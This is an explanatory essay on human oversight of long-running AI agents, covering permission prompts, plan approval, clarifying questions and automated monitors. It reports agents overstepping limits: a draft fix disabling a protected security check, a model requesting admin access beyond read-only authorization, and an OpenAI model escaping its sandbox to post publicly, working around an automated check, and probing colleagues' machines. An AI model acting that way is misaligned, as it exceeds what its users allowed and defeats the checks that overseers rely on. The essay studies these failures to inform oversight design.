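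In another of Anthropic's examples, a monitoring program starts a routine when a website produces too many errors. The agent drafts a fix, and the on-call engineer reviews it. Suppose the draft also switches off a security check that the routine's owner had told the agent to leave alone. No person started the run or permitted that change, but the engineer can reject it.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) similarly separates the people involved. One person or institution delegates authority, an operator may approve actions or take over, and other people live with the consequences without having either role. A customer who receives a mistaken email is in the third group. These distinctions don't settle who is legally responsible.

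Authorization is ambiguous because the person and the computer system may permit different things. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. In a case described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and an automated check caught the mismatch. The user had authorized only read access, even if the account's credentials would have allowed more.

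### The argument from human initiation

A common reassurance about AI products is that they do nothing until someone asks. As an argument for safety, it goes roughly like this:

1. No run starts without a request.
2. A human makes each request.
3. What follows a request is small enough for someone to check before the next one.
4. So people can halt the system by not asking again.

Ordinary chat fits this well, since a user who gets a bad answer can close the window. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which people seldom state. Without it, deciding not to ask again prevents the next run but doesn't affect the current one.

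Premise 3 is the first to fail in long runs. Suppose a person typed the request and nothing else can start a run, so premises 1 and 2 are true. If the run then makes thousands of tool calls while the person is at lunch, nobody will check the work until most of it is done.

In its data on other companies' agents, Anthropic's usage study found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. According to the study, one likely explanation is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. These figures are approximate because Claude judged each call without seeing the whole run, and people may have checked some of the work later.

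Conclusion 4 therefore needs a condition. If people stop making requests, the system becomes inactive once every live run has ended, provided that those runs have left nothing scheduled. The wait hardly matters when the median turn is 45 seconds, but nobody can say how long it will be when a run has no time limit.

### Two thousand calls

Suppose each tool call has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious effect that nobody authorized. This rate is invented for illustration, and the true rate must depend heavily on the agent's tools and credentials. If the calls are independent, the chance of at least one such effect in n calls is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. The table also shows how long a person would take to read every call at ten seconds each.

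| Tool calls | Chance of a serious unauthorized effect | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 200 | 2% | 33 minutes |
| 2,000 | 18% | 5 hours 33 minutes |

If the agent makes a call every five seconds, it will finish 2,000 calls in under three hours. Ten seconds is not long to understand a shell command, but a person who spends that long on each call will have read only half of them by then.

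*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same mathematics. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of a flawless run falls to s after ln s / ln p steps. When p is already close to 1, a small improvement allows many more steps. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per call, a run can make about 100 calls before the risk of an error reaches 1%. For 2,000 calls to be as safe as 20 are at that rate, the rate would have to fall to 1 in a million.

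The calculation assumes that calls are independent and that the risk per call stays the same throughout the run. Both assumptions are doubtful.

The 18% figure assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster, fewer runs go wrong, but each bad run has more bad effects. For example, if bad effects come only from runs in which the agent has misunderstood its task, and each of those runs produces 20, then an average rate of 1 in 10,000 calls means that only 1% of the 2,000-call runs contain any. A user could easily see dozens of good runs, stop checking, and then get all 20 bad effects at once.

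There is evidence that errors persist through a run. In 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems studied by Wang and colleagues, the original fault typically entered about 18% of the way through, long before the failure was visible. In 72% of the runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Claude annotated the runs. The sample contains only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often runs fail. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the assumption of independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law" and suggests that long runs tend to either end well or derail completely.

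The studies disagree on whether the risk of failure stays constant. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models, one of which completed 22% of the long tasks. It would have completed 33% if its failure rate had stayed the same as on short tasks.

*Beyond pass@1* attributes such gaps to correlated errors. This explanation seems incomplete, because clustered errors alone would leave more runs error-free. The long tasks may also have been harder from the start. Another model failed to complete even the first part of the task in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones.

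The philosopher Toby Ord has argued for the opposite trend, that the failure rate of AI agents declines as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed a constant failure rate as a simple model of METR's results. He revised this in February 2026 after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the data. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* describes the trend with an exponent that equals 1 if the rate is constant and is lower if the rate declines. The exponent was about 0.6 for the AI agents.

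These findings imply very different risks over 2,000 calls. If the cumulative risk grows with an exponent of 0.6, a hundredfold increase in calls multiplies it by about 16, from 0.2% to about 3%. If the risk per call instead rises by a third over the run, in line with *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, the 18% becomes about 21%.

Neither figure is a forecast. The studies measured failed steps and failed tasks, but an agent can fail without causing harm, and it can leak a customer's data while completing a task. Ord also compares tasks that take humans different amounts of time, rather than following the calls within one run. He adds that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but give task lengths that differ by a factor of 20 for a 99% success rate. The data are least informative about rare failures, and serious unauthorized effects are presumably rare.

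### What the human request still provides

However long a run lasts, the human request that started it guarantees that the run has a definite beginning and that others can trace it to a person. People can also start only so many runs. If 30 employees may each start two a day, for example, the total is at most 60 a day. When no run is live and nothing is scheduled, the system stays inactive.

Everything a routine does through its owner's GitHub or Slack account appears under the owner's name, so a colleague with a complaint knows whom to ask. But the name doesn't show whether the owner wrote the message, read it or knew about it.

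The human request does not limit what happens inside each run. Those 60 runs might make 600 tool calls or 120,000. Any limit has to come from the harness, the permissions or the supplier, as with Google's 60-minute cap on research runs, and it would work equally well if a timer had started the run. Without a limit, the person who made the request doesn't know when the run will end. They also don't know its steps unless they follow the trajectory or read it afterwards.

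The user also hasn't consented to each effect. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 2,000 calls would include 16 irreversible actions. The user may have wanted all 16, but a request made hours earlier can hardly show that they agreed to the wording and recipient of each email.

### The person chose the goal, the moment and the permissions

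Defenders of long runs reasonably reply that a person still decided what the agent should do, when it should start and what it could access. It seems odd to say that a process is outside human control because a person didn't approve every file search.

Anthropic similarly writes that effective oversight requires "being in a position to intervene when it matters", not approving every action. Its data on Claude Code give this some support. New users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions behind them. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests they were watching it more.

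The reply is right that requiring approval for every call is a poor standard, but most of the protection it describes comes from the permissions and the chance to intervene. A sandbox without network access or credentials limits the damage equally well whether a human or a timer starts the run, and a human request doesn't make an agent with the password to a live database any less dangerous.

Human initiation matters most for the timing of a run. A person who knows that the shop is in the middle of its biggest sale may put off a database change until Monday, while a timer would start it on schedule. But that knowledge goes out of date as the run continues, and after several hours the timing may no longer be good.

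People often choose permissions by accepting a default or a recommended setting. Anthropic gives each new routine access to every outside service its owner has connected, unless the owner removes some, and the agent can make changes in those services without asking. GitHub recommends enabling all permissions in the autopilot mode of Copilot CLI, its coding agent, and warns that this lets the agent alter and delete files. Someone who accepts these settings has authorized a wide range of actions, perhaps without thinking about many of them.

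The evidence on interruptions is also limited because it comes from interactive sessions, in which users could press a key when something looked wrong. They can't interrupt a run while they are asleep. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

### When software answers "continue"

Some systems do stop and ask before they carry on, which might seem to restore premise 3. Whether it does depends on who answers.

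*Supervisor Agent long-running tasks*, documentation from Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses, describes how an agent handles a task that takes longer than one API request allows. Before the request times out, the agent pauses and sends a message asking to continue. The customer's application must send a matching response in a new request, and the agent then resumes. This repeats until the task is complete. In Playground, Databricks' test interface, the software sends the response for the user, who sees one uninterrupted conversation.

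In the example, the pause comes after 16 tool calls. At that pace, a run of 2,000 calls would take 125 requests, and a human would have made only the first. So premise 2 fails, and someone counting the requests might conclude that a person had allowed the work to continue 124 times. The pauses exist because of a time limit. Databricks' *Supervisor API (Beta)* offers a background mode that needs only one request, so the same work could appear as 125 requests or as one.

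Databricks requires a response before the work continues, but it lets the developer decide whether a person gives it. A developer could make the pause a real check by having the application show the user what the agent has done and wait for the user's answer.

Other products automate the decision to continue as well as the message. In autopilot mode, GitHub's agent starts each further interaction itself until it judges the task complete, it meets a problem it can't get past, or the user stops it. Users can choose to cap the number of continuations.

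Claude Code's /goal command lets the user set a condition such as "all tests pass". After each turn, a second model reads the conversation and decides whether the agent should keep working. Anthropic explains that auto mode, which replaces approval prompts with an automated check, removes per-tool prompts, while /goal removes per-turn prompts. OpenAI's Codex also has a /goal command.

The model that judges whether the goal has been met doesn't run commands or open files, so it relies on what the working agent has reported. It also judges from the conversation whether the agent has reached any limit the user adds, such as "or stop after 20 turns".

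A limit in /goal restores something like conclusion 4. If background work keeps a goal waiting in an interactive session, Claude Code can start a turn by itself to check on it. It does this at most three times, then waits for the user's next prompt before starting more. Earlier versions had no such cap.

### When a person clicks without reading

If a person answers each request to continue by clicking without reading, they have restarted the work and formally authorized it, but they haven't reviewed anything.

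This seems to be common. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that rate is not damning by itself. To learn more, the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

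The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even if real users did several times better, they would still miss many dangerous commands. In the example of 2,000 calls, a person who reviewed every call by hand and caught 5% of the serious unauthorized effects would reduce the risk from 18% to about 17%.

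A person who approves each request without reading it still limits the run in a way that automatic approval doesn't. If they leave, the run halts at the next pause, so the agent can't keep working overnight without them.

The rate of refusal also depends on what users are asked to approve. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

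### When a run schedules the next one

A run can also end and leave work for later. With Claude Code's /loop command, a user can have the agent repeat a task, such as checking whether a build has finished. If the user doesn't set an interval, the model chooses a delay between one minute and one hour after each pass. Anthropic says that if a pass ends without scheduling another or stopping the loop, the harness schedules one more pass for about 20 minutes later.

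No run is active between two passes of the loop, but the agent will start working again even if the user has stopped asking for anything. If the user leaves a background session by pressing Ctrl+C twice while the agent is idle, the loop keeps running unless they press Esc first.

Every run in the loop still results from a person's request. But a cap on the number of runs that people start no longer does much to limit the total number of runs. A task that repeats every hour for a week adds 168 runs to the one the user started. At ten tool calls each, those added runs would make 1,680 calls.

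Anthropic limits this by making recurring tasks expire after seven days, when they run one last time. They also run only while Claude Code is open, although a background session can keep it open without a terminal window. People can therefore still stop these tasks by not asking again, but it may take a week. Routines run on Anthropic's servers even when the owner's laptop is closed, and the owner can stop a recurring one by pausing its schedule or deleting it. To be sure that the agent will stay idle, a person has to check the scheduled tasks and routines as well as the runs in progress.

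## Clarifying questions and plan approval before the run

People usually stay at the keyboard for a minute or two after sending a request, and the agent hasn't changed anything yet, so this is the easiest time to correct a misunderstanding. The agent can ask a question, show a plan or wait for permission, and products often combine these steps.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix an online shop that charges some customers the wrong sales tax. The agent might ask a clarifying question, such as "Should I correct past orders too?", to find out what the developer wants. It might also present a plan to find the code that calculates tax, write a test that reproduces the error, correct the rates and run the other tests. Approval permits the agent to start. Any of these can happen without the others. A developer may answer a question and never see a plan, or approve a plan without reading it.

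### What current products offer

ChatGPT's deep research may ask clarifying questions, and it proposes a research plan that the user can edit before the research begins. OpenAI says that the user can review the plan, but does not say that the run waits until the user accepts it.

OpenAI's research models work differently through the API than in ChatGPT. According to *Deep research*, an OpenAI guide for developers, the request must be complete because the models start researching without asking for missing information. A developer who wants ChatGPT's clarifying and rewriting steps has to build them. In the rewriting step, a model may expand a vague request with details the user never chose. If a program sends the request at night, nobody is there to answer questions, so the developer has to settle the details when setting up the program.

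Google offers developers a setting called "collaborative planning", which lets users revise and approve a plan before the research starts. It is off by default. When it is on, the first request returns a plan instead of a report. The user can then ask for changes, such as more on competitors and less on history, and get a revised plan each time. To approve the plan, the developer sends another request with the setting off. Leaving the setting out of a request also turns it off, so a developer who forgets it when asking for a change will start the research by accident. Software can also send the approval without showing anyone the plan.

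The coding agent Claude Code has a plan mode, in which it reads the project and presents a plan before editing any files. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that Claude Code also has a tool for asking the user questions, but that agents rarely use such features at the right time.

### When a question is worth asking

An agent should ask a clarifying question when the chance of misreading the request (p) multiplied by the resulting loss (L) exceeds the burden of asking (c), or pL > c.

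Suppose there is a 25% chance that the agent has misunderstood a request and will waste a two-hour run. The average loss is 0.25 × 120 = 30 minutes, so a question that takes the user two minutes is well worth asking. It is worth asking whenever the chance of a misreading is above 2/120, or about 1.7%. For a five-minute run the threshold is 2/5, or 40%, so it often makes sense for an agent to guess on a small task and let the user correct it.

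This assumes that the answer removes the misunderstanding. If it does so only half the time, the question saves 15 minutes on average instead of 30. The calculation also treats a minute of the agent's time as equal to a minute of the user's. Someone who can do other work while the agent runs might value their own time more, but the question in the example would still be worth asking until they valued it at 15 times the agent's.

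*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks of asking a question: it interrupts the user, it holds up the work until the answer comes, and too many questions erode the user's trust. The two minutes cover only the interruption. If the agent asks at midnight and can do nothing else until the user wakes up, the question delays the work by eight hours, far more than the 30 minutes at stake. The same question would have taken two minutes if the agent had asked it before the user went to bed.

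The calculation changes when a misreading could cause an irreversible effect. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to tell customers about new prices, and there is a 2% chance that it will email all of them when the owner meant only those with a subscription. The emails can't be recalled. If staff would need 20 hours to deal with the confused replies, the average loss from not asking is 24 minutes, so the agent should ask. The time wasted on the five-minute run would average only six seconds, which wouldn't justify a question on its own.

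Some losses, such as the exposure of a patient's medical records, can't sensibly be measured in staff hours. An average across runs is a poor guide to these losses, because the runs that went well don't compensate the patient who was harmed. It makes sense for the agent to ask before any action that could cause such a loss, even when it is very unlikely to have misread the request, but it can do so during the run.

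The hardest number for the agent to estimate is p, the chance that it has misunderstood the request, because an agent that has misunderstood completely may well put p near zero.

### Agents often don't notice what is missing

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested how deep research agents handle incomplete questions. To find out what people leave out, they collected two weeks of queries from three junior researchers and compared first attempts with final versions. In 176 cases, the final version added something missing from the first. It added a limit on scope, such as a period or a population, in 45% of these cases, a technical term in 37% and a preference about the answer in 33%.

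They then had a model remove the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks. For example, it changed "NSAIDs" to "pain relievers" in a question about drugs and bleeding around the brain. Three agents answered both versions of each question, and another model scored each answer against the complete version.

Removing the scope or the technical terms lowered scores significantly for most agents and benchmarks. Removing preferences mattered less. Wen and colleagues could check the citations for two of the agents, and these supported the claims about as well as before. Checking the links in such a report would therefore reveal few more problems than usual, even though the report answered a different question.

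The agents most often answered without any sign of noticing that something was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking. In three of the four conditions, these answers lost more quality than answers from agents that showed no sign of noticing. Agents may be more likely to notice the gaps that are hardest to fill by guessing, so this doesn't mean that stating an assumption does harm. But the user learns of the assumption only when the report arrives.

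The study left out closed commercial products, so it didn't measure how well ChatGPT's clarifying questions work. A separate model used only to question the user might do better than a research model that has to decide whether to interrupt its own work.

Older coding agents had similar trouble. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shortened 500 reports of software bugs and let agents question a simulated user who had the full text. The models are now out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. When the instructions only allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask in 44% of the cases where information was missing and asked needlessly in 8% of the others. When the instructions described asking as critical to success, those figures fell to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instructions. When encouraged to ask, Llama 3.1 70B did so in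 over 90% of cases, whether or not anything was missing.

### What an answer is worth, early and late

Answers to clarifying questions help agents a great deal. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask questions, success on the shortened reports rose by up to 74% in relative terms. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full reports.

Pu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with newer models. They removed one or two details from each task and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On tasks that require outside tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% with full instructions. With details missing, it solved 47%, or 78% when it could question a simulated user.

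The gap between 100% and 47% exaggerates how often ordinary requests go wrong. Pu and colleagues used only tasks that Opus and two other models could solve with full instructions, and they chose half of the incomplete versions because agents had consistently failed them. They also noticed that vague wording can be worse than omission. Agents given a phrase like "the file" often assumed confidently which file it meant, whereas they might have asked if the request had not mentioned a file.

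Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer to a clarifying question loses its value during a run. They inserted the missing information at fixed points rather than waiting for the agents to ask. The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts when the request left the goal unclear.

| When the agent learned the goal | Tool-use tasks | Coding tasks |
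|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 46% |

On the tool-use tasks, the agent had to learn the goal almost at once. These runs had only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark came at the first or second action. On the coding tasks, a late answer still helped considerably, perhaps because an agent can rewrite its code. Each column has only about 20 combinations of task and model, which probably explains why the coding figures go up and down.

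Gulati and colleagues claim in their abstract that an answer after the midpoint of a run is worse than no answer. Their coding results contradict this for every kind of missing information they tested. They also conclude that information about which data to use keeps its value until about halfway, but agents that received it at that point succeeded on 36% of the tool-use tasks, compared with 33% for agents that never received it.

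Still, the results give a good reason to settle the goal before the run. The models didn't do this on their own. In 100 sessions each on simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked for clarification in 52, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

But many gaps become apparent only once the work has begun. With this in mind, Trinh and colleagues built 300 coding and database tasks and had people plant three to five gaps in each. One task asks how many "quick pit stops" there were in a set of races. An agent might reasonably expect the database to define "quick", and it has to look to find out that there is no definition.

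On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task text. The benchmark is designed to produce this difference, so the 11% is not an estimate for ordinary requests. But the result shows that an agent can ask sensible questions at the start and still miss most of what it needs to know.

Exploring was not enough either. Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. On the coding tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. The agent had to resolve every gap to complete a task, so resolving three out of four still meant failure. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with rewards for well-aimed questions, and both its questions and its success rate improved, which suggests that agents can learn to ask better questions.

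A practical compromise is to let the agent read before it asks. In the experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the newer Claude models explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six questions straight away, including some the code could have answered, and obtained about as much information. The user has to stay nearby for a few minutes while the agent reads, but the agent still asks its questions before changing anything.

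### The cost of too many questions

An agent could avoid most misreadings by asking about everything, but after enough questions the user would be better off doing the work themselves. The rule for when to ask therefore applies to each question separately, and later questions tend to be less useful.

Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about its user. Across 300 runs, when told the user was a busy executive, the agent asked 124 questions, and the answers raised its average progress on the tasks by 16.7 percentage points. With no description of the user, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When told the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The first 62 extra questions added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added only 2.3.

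Agents also ask many irrelevant questions. On the coding tasks of Trinh and colleagues, only 26% of Opus 4.6's questions concerned a real gap. Their benchmark penalises this by scoring agents on the harmonic mean of the share of questions that are relevant and the share of gaps that the agent resolves, which stays low if either share is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four gaps out of five scores 14.5%, because only 8% of its questions were relevant.

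The simulated users in these experiments answered the fiftieth question as carefully as the first. Real people would probably become less careful, given how readily they approve permission prompts. A careless answer may be worse than no answer, because the agent will treat it as an instruction.

### What a plan can reveal

An agent can ask a clarifying question only if it notices that something is unclear, but a user who reads its plan can spot a misreading that the agent hasn't noticed. Gulati and colleagues give the example of an agent that spends 30 actions on a table for a quarterly report before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. An agent that was sure about calendar quarters would not have asked. If its plan had included "add up revenue from January to March", the user could have corrected it in seconds, but a vaguer step such as "compile the quarterly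 figures" would not have revealed the mistake.

A useful plan spells out the details the agent could have wrong. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission requests, which suggests that they find things to correct in plans, although some may just have changed their minds.

People also miss things. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the study examined what happened when people took part in the planning, the execution or both.

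Taking part helped people repair poor plans and correct errors during execution. It did not help them judge when to trust the agent, perhaps because a plausible plan could convince them that a wrong result was right. They also found the work mentally demanding and became less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, their involvement made the plan worse. The agents studied are now out of date. Today's agents probably write better plans, but their wrong plans may be harder to recognise.

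### What approving a plan permits

Suppose an agent's plan for tidying up a shop's customer database includes the step "merge duplicate records", and the owner approves it. An hour later, the agent merges all records that share an email address, including those of a married couple. The owner could not have objected to this rule when approving the plan, because the agent chose it only after looking at the data.

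A plan describes steps in general terms, while a tool call has exact arguments, such as a file name, an amount or a list of recipients. Chen and colleagues observe that a single checkbox or command argument can have disproportionate consequences. A plan that listed every argument would be nearly as long as the trajectory, and the agent couldn't write it in advance because many arguments depend on the results of earlier calls.

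Plans also become obsolete. The agent that set out to correct the shop's tax rates may discover that the rates come from an outside supplier, so editing the shop's own files would change nothing. Chen and colleagues mention other surprises, such as information already stale when the agent reads it and permission prompts that appear only after the agent has made a plan. The agent then has to choose between following a plan that no longer makes sense and doing something nobody approved.

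Plan approval can reasonably cover at most the goal and the general method, as the person could have understood them at the time. It does not show that they accepted a particular argument or a new step. If the plan includes "send the invoices", a person who cares about the amounts still has to see them before the invoices go out.

### Holding the run to the plan

In the simplest design, the approved plan is only text in the context. The model will usually follow it, but nothing prevents a tool call that departs from it, and the plan may lose details when the harness compacts the context. Google's planning sequence seems to work this way, since its instructions for approving a plan don't mention any check that later searches match it. For research that only reads, the lack of enforcement is mostly an advantage, because the agent can follow up a manufacturer that nobody thought to put in the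 plan.

A harness can also enforce parts of a plan. It might let the agent edit files only in the tax folder, write only to 12 listed addresses and change no more than 50 records, and refuse any other call regardless of what the model outputs. Settings such as a list of permitted tools already do some of this. If users see these limits along with the plan, they know much more precisely what they are approving.

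However, a harness can enforce only what software can test. It can check that an edit is in the tax folder, but it can't easily check that the agent has corrected only the mistaken rates, so it would allow an edit that halved every rate. Enforcement also makes it harder for the agent to adapt. If the error turns out to be in another folder, the agent can't fix it, even though the developer would have allowed the change.

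In a third design, the agent must return for approval when it departs from the plan. The user then sees the actual call with its arguments, which they couldn't have seen before the run. But something has to detect the departure, and a model that overlooks gaps in a request may also overlook its own departures. Zhu and Cai argue that a check on an agent's work should compare the observed state with what the user asked for, instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded. The same reasoning suggests that the harness should detect departures and, when a call falls outside the limits, ask the user about it instead of refusing it.

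The limits determine how often the user has to respond. If they are too narrow, the agent will ask for approval every few minutes and the user will start approving without reading, or the run will sit idle all night after one harmless departure from the plan. For the tax repair, the developer could let the agent read any file and edit anything in its own copy of the code, but require it to ask before changing the rates in the live shop.

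## Oversight while the run is under way

A rule such as "ask before changing the rates in the live shop" applies to one tool call at a time. That works when a single call causes the harm. But harm can also build up over several calls, and someone who approves them one by one may not notice it.

### Steps that add up

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for a sales report. The agent reads the customer table to get the figures and saves its working files, which include customers' names, in a folder. Half an hour later, it asks to make the folder public so that an outside designer can fetch the charts. The approval prompt shows only the folder name and a sharing setting, so the owner may well approve. That would make the customers' names public, which the owner would have refused if the prompt had shown that the folder contained them.

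Stricter permissions don't necessarily help. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that an agent can stay within all its permissions and still do more than the task called for. Permission prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents damaging files. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

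A better approval prompt could remind the owner what is in the folder. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links the pending action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequence. To produce that screen, the software must first review the trajectory and identify which of several hundred earlier calls matter.

### OpenAI's long-running model

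OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives the clearest account of this problem in practice. It describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to post theirs publicly on GitHub. The sandbox should have prevented the post, and earlier models had given up, but this one kept trying for an hour and found a way out.

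OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record entries cite it, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 submitted while another company was testing the model on the same contest.

Someone who reviewed only the final call would have seen an ordinary contest entry. They would have needed to see the instruction from the start of the run to recognise it as a violation.

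In another case, the model learned that other systems had already solved its problem and tried to obtain their private solutions. An automated check blocked one attempt, and the model worked around the check. It was open about this in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, so anyone reading the trajectory would have known what it was doing. The check, however, examined each action separately.

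OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. It trained the model to remember them better and reports that the model then behaved as intended for longer, though it gives no figures. OpenAI doesn't attribute the public post to forgetting, and the model may have remembered the instruction about Slack but given more weight to the contest's instruction.

### The monitor and the replay test

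After these incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it grows. The monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a constraint set by the user. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the run and decides whether to continue it. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the model had done and when the monitor had intervened.

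OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and running the model again. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention by the time of the report several weeks later.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of cases or the share caught. It acknowledges that the model may not repeat an action in a replay, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction, so the runs before and after may have contained different misbehaviour. The test also used known incidents, and OpenAI built the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so the test can't show how well the monitor would catch a new kind of failure.

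The label "low severity" also needs careful interpretation. In one of the incidents the monitor missed, the model, without good reason, explored other machines under its user's account and tried to enter some belonging to colleagues. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on the machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. If OpenAI rated the incident as minor for that reason, the rating reflects luck as well as the quality of the monitor.

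### How Claude Code users supervise it

Few companies have a monitor like OpenAI's, so users supervise most runs. In February 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed data on how users do this. Its study drew on millions of interactions, and the figures below come from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. Claude classified the content because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading it.

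The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median stayed at around 45 seconds. The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic suggests that users were also learning to trust the product and giving it more ambitious work. The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled within weeks and people went back from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

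Users with 750 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval about twice as often as new users, and experienced users also interrupt it nearly twice as often. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments and that some of its questions may be unnecessary.

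### Watching more or reviewing less

Anthropic thinks people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Beginners who approve each action have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users interrupt more often, which suggests they haven't stopped paying attention.

The other reading is that people review less because they get tired of it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Anthropic's later figures fit this reading quite well. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts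 bypassed.

The reasons for interrupting don't establish whether users were following the work. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that the user was. But 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a user can stop a run out of impatience without having read anything. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

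The experienced users are also an unusual group. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users approve each action partly because the default settings require it.

Each reading is probably true of some people. The data count key presses, but what matters is how often harmful actions get past each group. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers who were asked to approve each action let most of the dangerous commands through, so experienced users who switch off the prompts may be giving up very little protection. The experiment didn't include people who only watch a run, though, so it doesn't show that watching works better. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers,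 notes that little is known about whether those who grant agents more autonomy also approve actions more carefully.

### Four forms of oversight

The table compares what a reviewer can see and when they can act.

| Form | What the reviewer sees | When the reviewer can act |
|---|---|---|
| Approval per action | One pending call, often just the command | Before that call |
| Live watching | Whatever the product displays while the person is looking | Between calls, if there is time |
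| Automated review | Every call it receives, and in some designs the whole trajectory | Before a call, or by pausing the session |
| Inspection afterwards | The full trajectory and its results | After the effects have taken hold |

Requiring approval for each action lets a person stop a mistake before it happens, but it shows them the least about the run. Inspecting the run afterwards shows them the most, but too late to stop any of its actions. Inspection is therefore most useful when the run produces only a proposal, such as a pull request that somebody still has to merge. If the run sends emails, inspection mainly helps people repair the damage and prevent similar mistakes.

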